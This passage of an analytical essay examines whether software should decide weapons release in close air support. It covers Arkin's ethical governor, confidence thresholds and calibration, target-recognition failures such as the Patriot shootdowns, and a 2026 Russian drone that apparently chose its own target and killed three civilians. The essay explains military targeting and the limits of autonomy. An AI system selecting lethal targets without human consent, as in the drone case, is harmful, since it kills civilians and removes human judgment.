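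Military files may understate misidentification because reviewers often rely on the same video that misled the crew. If nobody visits the site, a farmer killed by mistake can remain listed as an insurgent. Civilian deaths may go unreported even when the video is clear. After the Uruzgan strike, the special operations headquarters at first refused to report probable civilian deaths, although the Predator's video showed women and children, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*. The Pentagon defended the Kabul strike for more than two weeks. It admitted the mistake after journalists had traced the driver's movements.

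A larger gap is that most studies of civilian casualties don't count correct decisions. They begin with reports of harm, so they leave out strikes in which the crew identified the target correctly, as well as vehicles that crews followed, judged to be civilian and let go. Without those cases, researchers can identify common causes of failure but can't calculate a human error rate to compare with a machine's. Fifty misidentifications, for example, would be a 10% error rate if crews had attacked 500 targets, but 0.1% if they had attacked 50,000.

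## Release criteria written for a machine

On many bombing runs, a computer already sets the instant of release. The pilot marks the target and holds down the release button. The computer tracks the aircraft's height, speed and heading, and drops the bomb when it calculates that the bomb will land on the mark. If the pilot lets go before then, the bomb stays on the aircraft. At 250 metres per second, an aircraft covers 25 metres in a tenth of a second, so a pilot who timed the release of an unguided bomb by hand could easily hit the house next to the target.

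The pilot's consent to drop a bomb is therefore already separate from the timing of its release, which the computer calculates. Timing is a geometry problem, but consent depends on who is in the house and whether the attack would justify the harm.

### When software also gives consent

If software also supplies the consent, the last human decision comes earlier. A pilot holding the button can change their mind until the bomb leaves the aircraft, but a commander who activates an autonomous weapon may have made that decision an hour before release, when the street was empty. If a bus arrives in the meantime, the attack stops only if the software detects the bus and its criteria cover that case.

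Someone also has to set those criteria before knowing the circumstances. Software can withhold a weapon only on grounds that its designers wrote down or that it learned from its training examples, whereas a pilot can refuse for a reason nobody had thought of, such as seeing figures walk hand in hand while aircraft circle overhead.

If a program mistakenly treated hidden weapons as proof of hostility, the error would affect every aircraft running the program, whereas a pilot who made the same mistake would affect only their own strikes. But engineers who found the error could correct it across the whole fleet at once.

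### The general form of a release rule

The law of war and existing targeting procedures already contain the main parts of a release rule. The software may release a weapon only if:

1. its confidence that the target is lawful is above a set threshold
2. the expected harm to civilians is below a set limit
3. the area is clear of protected objects, such as hospitals
4. a person with the authority to do so has approved the attack, and the approval still applies

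If any condition fails, or if the software can't establish whether it holds, the weapon stays on the aircraft. Close air support already works much like this, since several people must agree to a release and any one of them can prevent it. (Whether a fixed limit can stand in for proportionality is a harder question, which a later section takes up.)

Four of the strikes described earlier show how much depends on what people or sensors feed into each condition.

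| Condition | What the software needs | A strike that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Target confirmed | The probability that the target is lawful | Uruzgan, where the drone crew and the analysts reported rifles that did not exist |
| Civilian harm below a limit | The number of people in and around the target | Mosul, where the approving officer did not know that the building was full |
| No protected objects | A current list and the true position of the aimpoint | The Kunduz hospital, whose coordinates were on the no-strike list |
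| Valid authority | An approval with limits of place and time | The Kunduz tankers, where Colonel Klein had authority but declared "troops in contact" when there were none |

Software would have had the clearest advantage at the hospital. Before firing, the gunship's crew sent coordinates that a program could have checked against the no-strike list in far less than a second. The program could have raised the alarm without needing to recognise anything or control the guns.

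Requiring several conditions at once blocks some justified attacks, as does giving both the controller and the crew a veto. Suppose each of the four conditions wrongly fails in 5% of justified attacks, and the failures are independent. All four would then pass in only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of justified attacks, so the rule would wrongly abort about 19 in every 100. Each extra condition can prevent some wrongful releases, but it can never add a release that a patrol in trouble needs.

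### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed a detailed version of such a rule between 2007 and 2009 with US Army funding. MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* reproduces the summary of his first report, which aimed to keep a robot's lethal actions within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The report's recommendations included suppressing unethical actions after the robot's software had proposed them. Arkin called the component that does this the "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds.

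The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It works through these steps:

1. **Authority.** People must have authorised lethal force and established a military need for it, and somebody must have accepted responsibility.
2. **Identification.** The robot's perception software labels each possible target, for example as a combatant or a noncombatant, and attaches a measure of certainty. The certainty must exceed a threshold that people set before the mission.
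3. **Prohibitions.** The governor checks every active rule that forbids an attack. One such rule applies if the target is close to a cultural landmark. A single match blocks the attack.
4. **Obligations.** At least one active rule, usually from the rules of engagement for that mission, must call for the attack. If none does, the robot holds fire even though nothing forbids it to shoot.
5. **Harm estimate.** The governor starts with the most effective weapon and searches for the release position that would neutralise the target with the least harm. If the harm is still too high for the target's military importance, it tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, the attack fails this step.
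6. **Veto.** A gate in front of the weapon controls lets through an attack that has passed every step. Otherwise it blocks the attack, the robot resumes its mission, and the governor reports which rule it applied.

The governor keeps the laws of war in a permanent store, which nobody can change without two-key permission, and the rules for a particular mission in a temporary one. It recomputes the evidence each time the robot proposes an attack, so its decision can change if the perception software detects the bus before release.

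*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype "responsibility advisor", which deals with the operator's responsibility before the mission begins. Arkin also designed a component modelled on guilt, which would change the robot's later behaviour according to the consequences of its attacks. Official reports can leave out civilian deaths, as happened at first after the Uruzgan strike, so a machine that relied on them might not change its behaviour after killing civilians.

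Arkin's team tested a prototype of the governor in simulation. In one demonstration, an uncrewed aircraft found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because of the rule on cultural sites. In another, the target was an enemy convoy near protected buildings, and the governor searched for a weapon and release position that would limit damage to the buildings.

These demonstrations showed that the program could apply its rules to the facts it received. The simulation supplied those facts, so the demonstrations did not measure how often a real camera would provide wrong ones, or whether the governor would make fewer mistakes than a crew. Arkin acknowledged that he was making a major assumption, that machines could eventually tell targets apart accurately in battle and soundly estimate the uncertainty of the result.

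### Hard judgments in the inputs

The main criticism, directed at that assumption, is that the hardest judgments are over before the governor begins. Its rule on cultural sites includes a term for whether the software has properly identified the target, which the governor treats as simply true or false. In the harm estimate, a single line of the algorithm checks whether the harm is too high given the military need. A good crew spends most of its effort identifying the target and weighing the harm against the military need.

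Arkin told the robotics site Robohub that the logic didn't have to be deep because in many cases it was so explicit. That fairly describes a rule against attacking hospitals, but it is less true of deciding whether the men in a pickup truck are fighters.

The governor would have stopped the attack in Kunduz if it had been given the gunship's true aimpoint and a current list of hospitals. But it would probably have allowed the attack in Uruzgan if it had received the same description as the helicopter crews. That description was wrong, so following the rules perfectly would not have saved the passengers.

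*Ready, Fire, Aim*, by Browne, Harp and two other Air Force officers, describes a similar gap in the more recent AlphaDogfight Trials, a Pentagon research contest in which a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights. The program, unlike the pilot, received perfect information about both aircraft. In real air combat, the officers write, displays can show friendly aircraft as enemies, or show aircraft where there are none. The paper is about fighting other aircraft, but the A-10 pilots near Basra also received false information about where friendly forces were.

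Arkin replies in part that machines should be compared with human soldiers. Tufts University course slides quote him as not expecting an unmanned system to be "perfectly ethical in the battlefield", but he argued that it could still behave more ethically than they do. A machine will sometimes misidentify people, but so do crews, so on this view critics would have to show that the machine will do so more often or with worse results.

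He also gave reasons to expect machines to do better than soldiers. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure. It needn't feel fear or anger, or force new evidence to fit an old belief. If its certainty is below the threshold, it can move to get a better view before deciding.

The argument about self-protection is weaker in close air support than in ground combat, because the danger of waiting is usually to the patrol. Using an aircraft that can be sacrificed doesn't remove that danger. The Predator crew that watched the Uruzgan convoy was in no danger itself, but still interpreted what it saw as a threat. The argument about fixed beliefs is stronger, provided that the program treats evidence evenly, which its designers would have to test.

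The governor's later history doesn't settle the argument. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers who hand in such a project "get little or no feedback" from the Defense Department. He told Robohub that his team was using a version of the governor in health care.

### What a confidence threshold means

A rule might require 95% confidence that a target is lawful. How strict that is depends on calibration, which is how closely the software's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the software is well calibrated, about 5 in 100 releases at the threshold will hit an unlawful target. If it is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95%, about 20 in 100 will, even though the operator sees the same number on the screen.

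Software can also lose its calibration without any change in its sensors. Suppose engineers calibrate it in a district where half the suspicious vehicles are hostile. Evidence that raises the probability that a vehicle is hostile from 50% to 95% must be 19 times as likely to come from a hostile vehicle as from a civilian one. In the next district, only one suspicious vehicle in ten is hostile, so the same evidence raises the odds from 1 to 9 to 19 to 9, a probability of about 68%. If nobody updates the software, it will still report 95%, and about 32 in 100 releases at that level will be wrongful.

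The designer still has a choice to make even if the software is perfectly calibrated. The next table covers 1,000 proposed attacks and assumes, for simplicity, that misidentification is the only possible reason to abort. The software reports 99% confidence in its target identification for 400 of them, 95% for 300, 80% for 200 and 50% for 100, and all these figures are accurate.

| Confidence required | Attacks carried out | Wrongful releases | Wrongful aborts |
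|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 109 | 0 |
| 80% | 900 | 59 | 50 |
| 95% | 700 | 19 | 210 |
| 99% | 400 | 4 | 495 |

Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% prevents 15 wrongful releases and causes another 285 wrongful aborts, or 19 for each wrongful release prevented. This is worthwhile only if a wrongful release is more than 19 times as bad as a wrongful abort. A threshold of c makes sense if a wrongful release is c ÷ (1 − c) times as bad, by the same arithmetic as in the first section. A designer who writes "99%" because it sounds safe is treating a wrongful release as 99 times as bad as a wrongful abort, perhaps without noticing.

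The right threshold also changes with the danger to the patrol. Arkin's design lets people set the threshold for each mission, but not adjust it minute by minute. A program can at least keep the danger to the patrol separate from the probability that the target is hostile, which the Predator pilot in Uruzgan failed to do.

### Holding fire when unsure

A program that falls short of its threshold can abstain without giving up on the attack, holding fire while it looks again or asks a person. Browne and colleagues regard this as a human strength. They say that pilots who know they don't understand a situation can admit it, seek more information and do something new to reduce the risk, and they call these "distinctly human behaviors".

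That goes too far as a claim about software, since the governor already has a rule for holding fire and seeking a better view when confidence is below a threshold. Their more serious objection is that autonomous systems cope badly with situations outside their training data. If that data included no tractors pulling trailers full of families, a program may report 97% confidence that one is a military truck. The threshold then offers no protection, because it stops the program from firing only when the reported confidence is low. People are sometimes wrongly confident too. The pilots near Basra noticed the orange panels, explained them away and stopped doubting.

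Looking again can also cause errors if the program releases a weapon the first time its confidence crosses the threshold. If each look at a civilian car has an independent 1% chance of wrongly crossing the threshold, the chance that this happens at least once in 100 looks is 63%. The program should instead combine the evidence from all its looks, including those that suggested the driver was innocent.

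### Authorising uncrewed wingmen

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, known as collaborative combat aircraft, to fly alongside its crewed fighters. At a Pentagon briefing in November 2022, officials described how these jets would get permission to fire. According to DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’*, Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel promised that a person would approve the release of any lethal weapon. He imagined an airman going through the possible targets and telling the aircraft "live, live, die". Major General Scott Jobe expected that, at least at first, the airman would be flying nearby and would give permission by pressing a button or marking the target on a screen.

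Jobe described the wingman as an extension of the fighter's own weapons bay. He saw no way at the time to field a fully autonomous version that would be effective and comply with the law of armed conflict. He had attacked ground targets in Afghanistan himself, and TWZ's *Autonomy With Limits Essential For Future Drones Air Force Generals Say* reports that he would have liked software there to work out the best route and put his aircraft in the right position. This would have helped him with flying, and the decision to attack would have remained his.

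The first live-fire test took place in 2026. In July the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A, built by Anduril, had fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* that the missile was inert and the target was digital. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the missile had tracked its target.

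The official announcement, DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), says the decision to release a weapon rests "exclusively" with a human operator. It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's critical weapons programmes, as saying that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) reports that software searched for the target, locked on and calculated an intercept course. A supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire, and the computer then handled the release.

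This resembles the held bomb button, where a person consents and a computer times the release, but the software now also finds the target. An operator who sees only a marked track on a screen may have little evidence of what it is beyond the software's own identification.

The second type of wingman, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, has since also fired an AIM-120. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, reported the test on 30 November and noted that the missile came from an internal weapons bay, which the YFQ-44A lacks. The target was again digital, according to Stassis (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. Earlier flights had checked that the aircraft carried out its operator's commands precisely. Both types are in production, and the Air Force wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032.

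Neither shot tested the judgments that close air support requires. A digital target has no people in or near it, and the programme has so far concentrated on fighting other aircraft, though that may change. *YFQ-44A Fury Has Been Fit Checked With Air-To-Ground Munitions* (Newdick, 2026) reported in September that Anduril was checking the fit of ground-attack weapons on its aircraft, including 500-pound guided bombs (the size that the F-15Es dropped on the Kunduz tankers) and 2.75-inch rockets. The Vietnamese report *UAV chiến đấu YFQ-44A Fury 'mở rộng hỏa lực'*, from Báo Mới, adds that Anduril had mounted the weapons but not yet flown them. The Air Force was still considering whether the next version should attack ground targets.

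If wingmen take on close air support, the Air Force will have to decide who must consent to weapons release. *Cockpit or Command Center*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that pilots direct the aircraft on missions that need quick adjustments and that command centres direct them where concentrating force matters more. Supporting a patrol under fire needs quick adjustments, which favours the pilot. But that pilot would have to consent to a second aircraft's weapons release while flying their own and talking to the controller.

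The promise of human consent is a principle of this programme and could change. New Atlas attributes the human order in the July test to a US protocol that forbids autonomous release, but the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contains no general ban. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated directive to account for AI's growing abilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised that April, goes further than the Air Force's statements. NDTV reported that it warns the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but doesn't supply them.

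## How well machines recognise targets and civilians in combat

Every release rule depends on how the software classifies the people and objects on the ground. "Recognition" covers four tasks that vary widely in difficulty. The table illustrates each one with a pickup truck stopped beside a village road, in view of an aircraft's camera.

| Task | Question about the truck | What would settle the answer |
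|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is there an object here, or only background? | The picture |
| Classification | Is it a pickup, a bus or a tank? | Usually the picture |
| Status | Are the people in it fighters or civilians? | Often facts outside the picture, such as whom they work for |
| Intent | What are they about to do? | What they do next |

Software does best at detection and classification, partly because of how engineers train and test it. People can reliably label a pickup truck in an aerial picture, and thousands of such labels give engineers plenty of examples and a dependable answer key. Labels that identify someone as a fighter are less certain. A program trained on labels from the analysts who wrongly confirmed rifles in Uruzgan would learn their mistake, and a test marked against the same labels would count it as correct.

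The picture may also lack the necessary detail. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, a five-metre pickup is 50 pixels long and easy to find. A person seen from directly above is about five pixels across the shoulders. A rifle is about ten pixels long but less than one wide, so it may appear as a faint line or disappear. A spade would look much the same. Smoke, trees and awkward angles hide more detail. A truck half hidden by a tree is often still recognisable, but the object in a passenger's hands may not be.

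Fighters are also far easier to disguise than vehicles. A fighter without a uniform can look like a farmer by leaving his rifle indoors. Intent is even harder to recognise, because a man burying a bomb and a man clearing a drain may look identical for the first few minutes.

### Scores for finding vehicles

The best-known comparison between soldiers and military software concerns one of the easier tasks, identifying a tank. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, uses software to label objects in drone video and other imagery. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell to less than 30% in snow.

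The program's lower score in snow is more informative than the gap between the soldiers and the software. A tank is the same object in snow, so the program must have relied partly on features of the scene that the snow changed. The percentages also leave out false alarms, so a program that called every vehicle a tank would score 100% but be useless for protecting farmers.

Those figures are now out of date. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, mentions reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose language model, through Maven in the war with Iran. It argues that the urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into a wider range of military settings than earlier, more limited systems covered. But use in a war doesn't show how accurate a system is, and each new setting may differ from the one in which engineers tested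 the software.

In a narrow test in September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry required each drone to detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, then hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* gives these conditions but no failure rate. The ministry also said successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, claims its add-on module raises hit rates two to five times.

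These claims are about reaching a target, so destroying a farmer's truck counts as a hit if the pilot locked the software on to it. The tenfold increase could also come from fitting the equipment to many more drones, without making each one more reliable.

### Why a program can be confident and wrong

A typical classifier has a fixed list of classes. It computes a score for each class from the features of the picture, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

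probability of a class = e^(score of that class) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

Suppose a program can label vehicles only as rocket launchers, buses or cars. For a typical launcher, it computes scores of 4, 1 and 0, which give a 94% probability of "launcher". A farmer then drives past in a lorry loaded with irrigation pipes, which never appeared in the training pictures. The program has learned to associate long parallel tubes with launchers, and this lorry carries more and longer tubes than any launcher it was trained on. The scores are 8, 2 and 0, so the program wrongly labels the lorry a launcher with a probability of 99.7%, higher than for the real launcher.

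The formula only compares the classes on the list with one another, so the probabilities must add up to 100% even if the object belongs to none of them. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a common type of neural network becomes almost completely confident about nearly any input if someone exaggerates its features enough. Their proof concerns extreme inputs, so it doesn't show how often a program would make this mistake on an ordinary road.

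Bad weather causes a milder form of the problem. Also in 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google degraded ordinary photographs with effects such as blur, noise and fog, and compared several ways of estimating a program's confidence. As the pictures got worse, accuracy fell and calibration generally worsened. Methods that were well calibrated on clean photographs could be badly calibrated on degraded ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks held up comparatively well.

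Those photographs weren't aerial and the programs are now old, so the exact results don't apply to current military systems. But they show why a confidence threshold set on clear days needs a separate test in smoke or snow.

To guard against misidentifying unfamiliar objects, engineers can add an "unknown" class, measure how far a picture lies from the training examples, or make the program hold fire when several networks disagree. These methods work only if the unfamiliar object also produces unusual measurements. Five networks trained on the same pictures may all have learned that parallel tubes indicate a launcher, and would then all mistake irrigation pipes for one.

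### Models that can say they don't know

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and answer in words rather than choosing from a fixed list, so they can reply that the picture doesn't show enough. In *HumblePRM*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) tested how often two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E4B, give that reply. The pictures came from general safety benchmarks, not from aircraft or battlefields.

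The 931 ambiguous cases each paired a picture with a question. Three larger AI models had all agreed that each pair contained possible signs of risk but too little evidence to judge it safe or unsafe with confidence. Before retraining, Qwen held back because of the ambiguity in 21.8% of these cases and Gemma in 12.1%. In the rest, they helped as if the scene were clearly safe.

Reddy and colleagues blame training that rewards only the final answer. A model may misdescribe a picture, or describe it correctly and then draw a conclusion that the description doesn't support. Someone marking only the answer can't tell these errors apart. The A-10 pilots near Basra made the second error with the orange panels.

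The researchers therefore trained another small model to mark the description and the confidence separately. They trained it on 3,000 worked examples, half of which contained a deliberate error in one of those two steps. They then used its marks to retrain Qwen and Gemma, and compared the results with retraining based only on the final answer.

| Model | Training | Held back on ambiguous pictures | Held back on clear, safe pictures |
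|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Original | 21.8% | 0.26% |
| Qwen | Marks for the final answer | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| Qwen | Marks for each step | 91.1% | 4.84% |
| Gemma | Original | 12.1% | 0.17% |
| Gemma | Marks for the final answer | 28.5% | 1.25% |
| Gemma | Marks for each step | 38.8% | 1.76% |

Marking each step helped Qwen a great deal, but Gemma still went ahead in 61% of the ambiguous cases. Retraining also increased false alarms. If 50 of every 1,000 pictures were ambiguous, the original Qwen would correctly hold back on about 11 of them and needlessly on two or three clear ones. The best retrained version would correctly hold back on about 46 and needlessly on another 46 clear ones. Half of its warnings to a crew would then be false alarms, though that might be acceptable when a wrongful release is much worse than a short delay.

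The size of the improvement depends heavily on the marking scheme. When the researchers used a different scheme on the same ambiguous cases, Qwen's score rose only from 49% to 62%. An AI model did the marking under both schemes, and the same model had helped choose the pictures. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that no people checked the labels or the marks, and that they didn't repeat the experiment to measure random variation. Their results are good evidence that small models often answer when they shouldn't and that training can change this, but they don't include an error rate for telling fighters from civilians.

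### Searching for civilians in a building

In a case like the crowded building in Mosul, software might help by searching material that no analyst has time to read. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a demonstration that Palantir, a key Maven contractor, gave at a 2025 AI exhibition in Washington.

One of Palantir's tools searches databases for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian sites within a chosen distance of a proposed target. The user chooses which lists to search, but the tool always includes the no-strike list. It does not use image recognition. Another tool uses AI to look for signs of civilians in news reports, aid workers' documents, photographs and social media, and a person accepts or rejects each result. A Palantir engineer said this second tool could help track transient civilians, the passers-by whom the collateral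 damage estimate excludes.

This was a vendor's demonstration, and the magazine reports no measurement of accuracy. A useful test would have to check both the buildings where the tool found signs of civilians and those where it found none. Suppose one building in five shelters a family, and the tool finds signs of civilians in 40% of those buildings and in 5% of the empty ones. A positive result would raise the chance that civilians are inside from 20% to 67%. A negative result would lower it only to about 14%, because the tool would miss most of the occupied buildings. If fighting cut off electricity and telephones, negative results would be even less informative.

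An operator who took "nothing found" to mean "nobody there" would ignore a risk of about one in seven that someone was there. Palantir also designed the tools for staff who plan targets, whereas a controller with a patrol under fire may not have time to review a list of old photographs and posts.

### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft in 2003

In an older case, from air defence, people relied on software to classify targets and killed members of their own side. The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies radar tracks from features such as speed, height and flight path. The system can fire automatically or leave the launch to the crew.

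On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The jet's identification equipment had probably failed, so it didn't respond to the battery's electronic identification signal. The Patriot crew believed a missile was heading for them, had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

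The inquiry criticised the criteria that produced the label. They were very broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, although the battery needed to recognise only what Iraq might fire. The crew had trained to recognise general threats and had little preparation for false alarms. Part of the battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, which made it harder to check the track with others.

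On 2 April 2003, a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 that had been mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew was ordered to ready its launchers. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots had engaged only nine ballistic missiles. When targets are that rare, false alarms can make up a large share of even a very accurate classifier's reports. Software that recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have reported about four friendly aircraft as missiles, so nearly a third of its missile reports would have been wrong. A program that looks for fighters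 in a village has the same problem if most of the people it examines are civilians.

The misclassifications are well established, but in the Tornado case a human crew also approved the launch, relying mainly on the computer's label. The aircraft's identification equipment did not respond, which seemed to confirm the label, but equipment on friendly aircraft can also fail. A rule for releasing weapons in close air support would need to treat a driver's failure to respond to a warning with the same caution, since he may not have heard or understood it.

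### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia in 2026

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian Molniya drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. In August, the New York Times reported that Ukrainian officers and investigators had concluded that the drone's own software chose its final target.

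The evidence in Meduza's *NYT* (2026) is that the drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the group was transmitting. Investigators found unencrypted Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers in the wreckage, so they could examine the terrain images the drones used for navigation and code showing what kinds of objects the software had been trained to attack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that Nvidia confirmed the identity of the modules in the Times' photographs. Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko's *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) reported AI-guided Molniyas over the city.

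The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering the drones as they arrived. They don't prove that software selected a target, because a drone can fly to fixed coordinates without a radio. The important evidence for target selection is the code, which only the Ukrainian side has described. Outlook India (2026) notes that Russia hasn't publicly confirmed autonomous targeting. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones, but Meduza points out that the wreckage of the one that killed three people doesn't appear in the Times' article.

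The software had probably selected the station's propane tanks, but Tom's Hardware reports that the drone failed to clear the apartment building on the way. These deaths therefore don't show that the software misidentified anything, since it may have recognised the tanks correctly. But software trained to find propane tanks could work perfectly without detecting the people standing next to them.

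More commonly, an operator selects a particular object and software guides the drone through the last few seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The Hindustan Times notes that both kinds of drone can have the same airframe, camera and computer. With the lock-on drone, a person has at least looked at the object. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators at Zaporizhzhia "selected a target category, not a victim".

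Two years earlier, a swarm of ten autonomous drones had already struck a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two combatants, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said of the selected area that "we know everything will be dead". If the swarm worked that way, people had to separate soldiers from civilians beforehand by picking an area where they expected only soldiers, which a controller supporting a patrol in a village can't do.

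Defenders in Zaporizhzhia now prop plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse drones' image recognition. It isn't clear how well this works, but the defenders can try a new arrangement in an afternoon, while the drones' developers must notice that their software is failing and find out why.

### Does recognising intent require human judgment?

Ray Ramos, who led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that machines can't replace human judgment in close ground combat. He begins with a mistake he made in August 2009, 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khost. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

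Ramos accepts that software might have changed the outcome by comparing the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over the open ocean. But he says modern AI depends on structured, repeatable situations with plenty of data, and that a street in wartime offers none of these. A child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers infer intent from behaviour and context, while software compares pixels with learned patterns and produces probabilities, which he does not consider judgment. He rejects the view, which he attributes to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others, that more data and computing power will overcome these limits.

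His point about unfamiliar and chaotic scenes is based on how machines perform now. The Maven figures and the original Qwen and Gemma results support it, but such evidence goes out of date. *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that this is a major problem for any ban or regulation based on the current state of technology. After retraining, Qwen became much more likely to decline when a picture didn't show enough, which is part of what people mean by good judgment.

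The Patriot shootdowns also qualify Ramos's contrast between the street and the sky. They happened in the sky, which he calls structured and predictable, with few objects to confuse a sensor. Errors still occurred there because the rules were broad, information was missing and real missiles were rare.

A rule for releasing weapons needs an accurate probability that the people in a truck are fighters. The claim that machines compute and don't judge may fairly describe how a classifier works, but it doesn't establish how often the classifier is wrong. For Ramos to be right that this limit is permanent, soldiers would have to use evidence that nobody could ever supply to a program, or use the same evidence in a way that no program could match. His examples show only that reading intent is difficult.

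Some errors are unavoidable whatever the technology. Suppose that 30 of every 100 men seen digging beside a certain road at night are planting bombs, the other 70 are clearing drains, and both groups look the same on video. With only the video, the best anyone could do is assume that every man is clearing a drain, and they would be wrong 30 times in 100. Neither more training data nor human understanding would help. A soldier on the ground could do better by asking a farmer or remembering that the road flooded yesterday. People could give a program some of this information, although the hesitation in a farmer's voice would be harder to convey.

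Ramos's argument is therefore stronger for a controller who has spent a week in the village than for a pilot 6,000 metres above it. The pilot, like a program, works from small figures on a screen and depends on what others report. Much of the human advantage that Ramos describes belongs to people on the ground, so the pilot has less of an advantage over a program given the same video and radio messages.

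Legal scholars have the same dispute in more general terms. Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised human who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Ramos misread the scene despite being well trained and well supported. In reply to Heller, Marta Bo challenges the claim that autonomous weapons will target more accurately than people ever have. Both objections are reasonable, because describing an ideal soldier or an ideal machine cannot establish whether people or machines are more accurate.

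Better recognition would also settle only part of the pilot's decision. In 2010, Houston Cantwell was flying one of two F-16s above an American convoy in an Afghan town when the convoy came under fire from four directions. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but that he and his wingman feared for the civilians nearby. They could see that no vehicles were exploding, and they held their bombs. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. Software could probably have detected that the vehicles were intact, but someone would still have had to decide whether the convoy should remain under fire to spare the people in the neighbouring houses.

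## Whether a machine can judge that civilian harm is excessive

Houston Cantwell's decision to leave the American convoy under fire combined three judgments: how many neighbours a bomb might kill, how much danger the convoy was in, and whether that danger justified the risk to the neighbours. The rule of proportionality requires anyone who attacks to make the same three judgments. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, calls the essence of the rule uncontroversial, but the rule is difficult to apply.

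Estimates of civilian harm and military advantage are forecasts. Someone who searched the house after the strike could count the dead and check the forecast of harm. The advantage is harder to check, because it is the difference between what happens if the aircraft attacks and what happens if it doesn't, and only one of these takes place. The advantage also depends on the commander's plan. Silencing a machine gun matters much more to a patrol that has to cross the road in front of it than to one about to leave by the back of the village.

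Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is a judgment rather than a forecast, so nothing that happens after a strike can prove that two civilian deaths were too many to accept for destroying one machine gun. Engineers can check whether software detects people correctly because there is a right answer, but they can check its judgment of excessive harm only against other people's opinions.

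### Two officers and one house

Suppose a machine gun in a house has pinned down four soldiers, and there is a one-in-five chance that two civilians are inside. Help is ten minutes away, and each soldier has a 15% chance of dying before it arrives. A bomb would destroy the gun and kill everyone in the house, and nothing less harmful would stop the gunfire. Two officers accept all these estimates.

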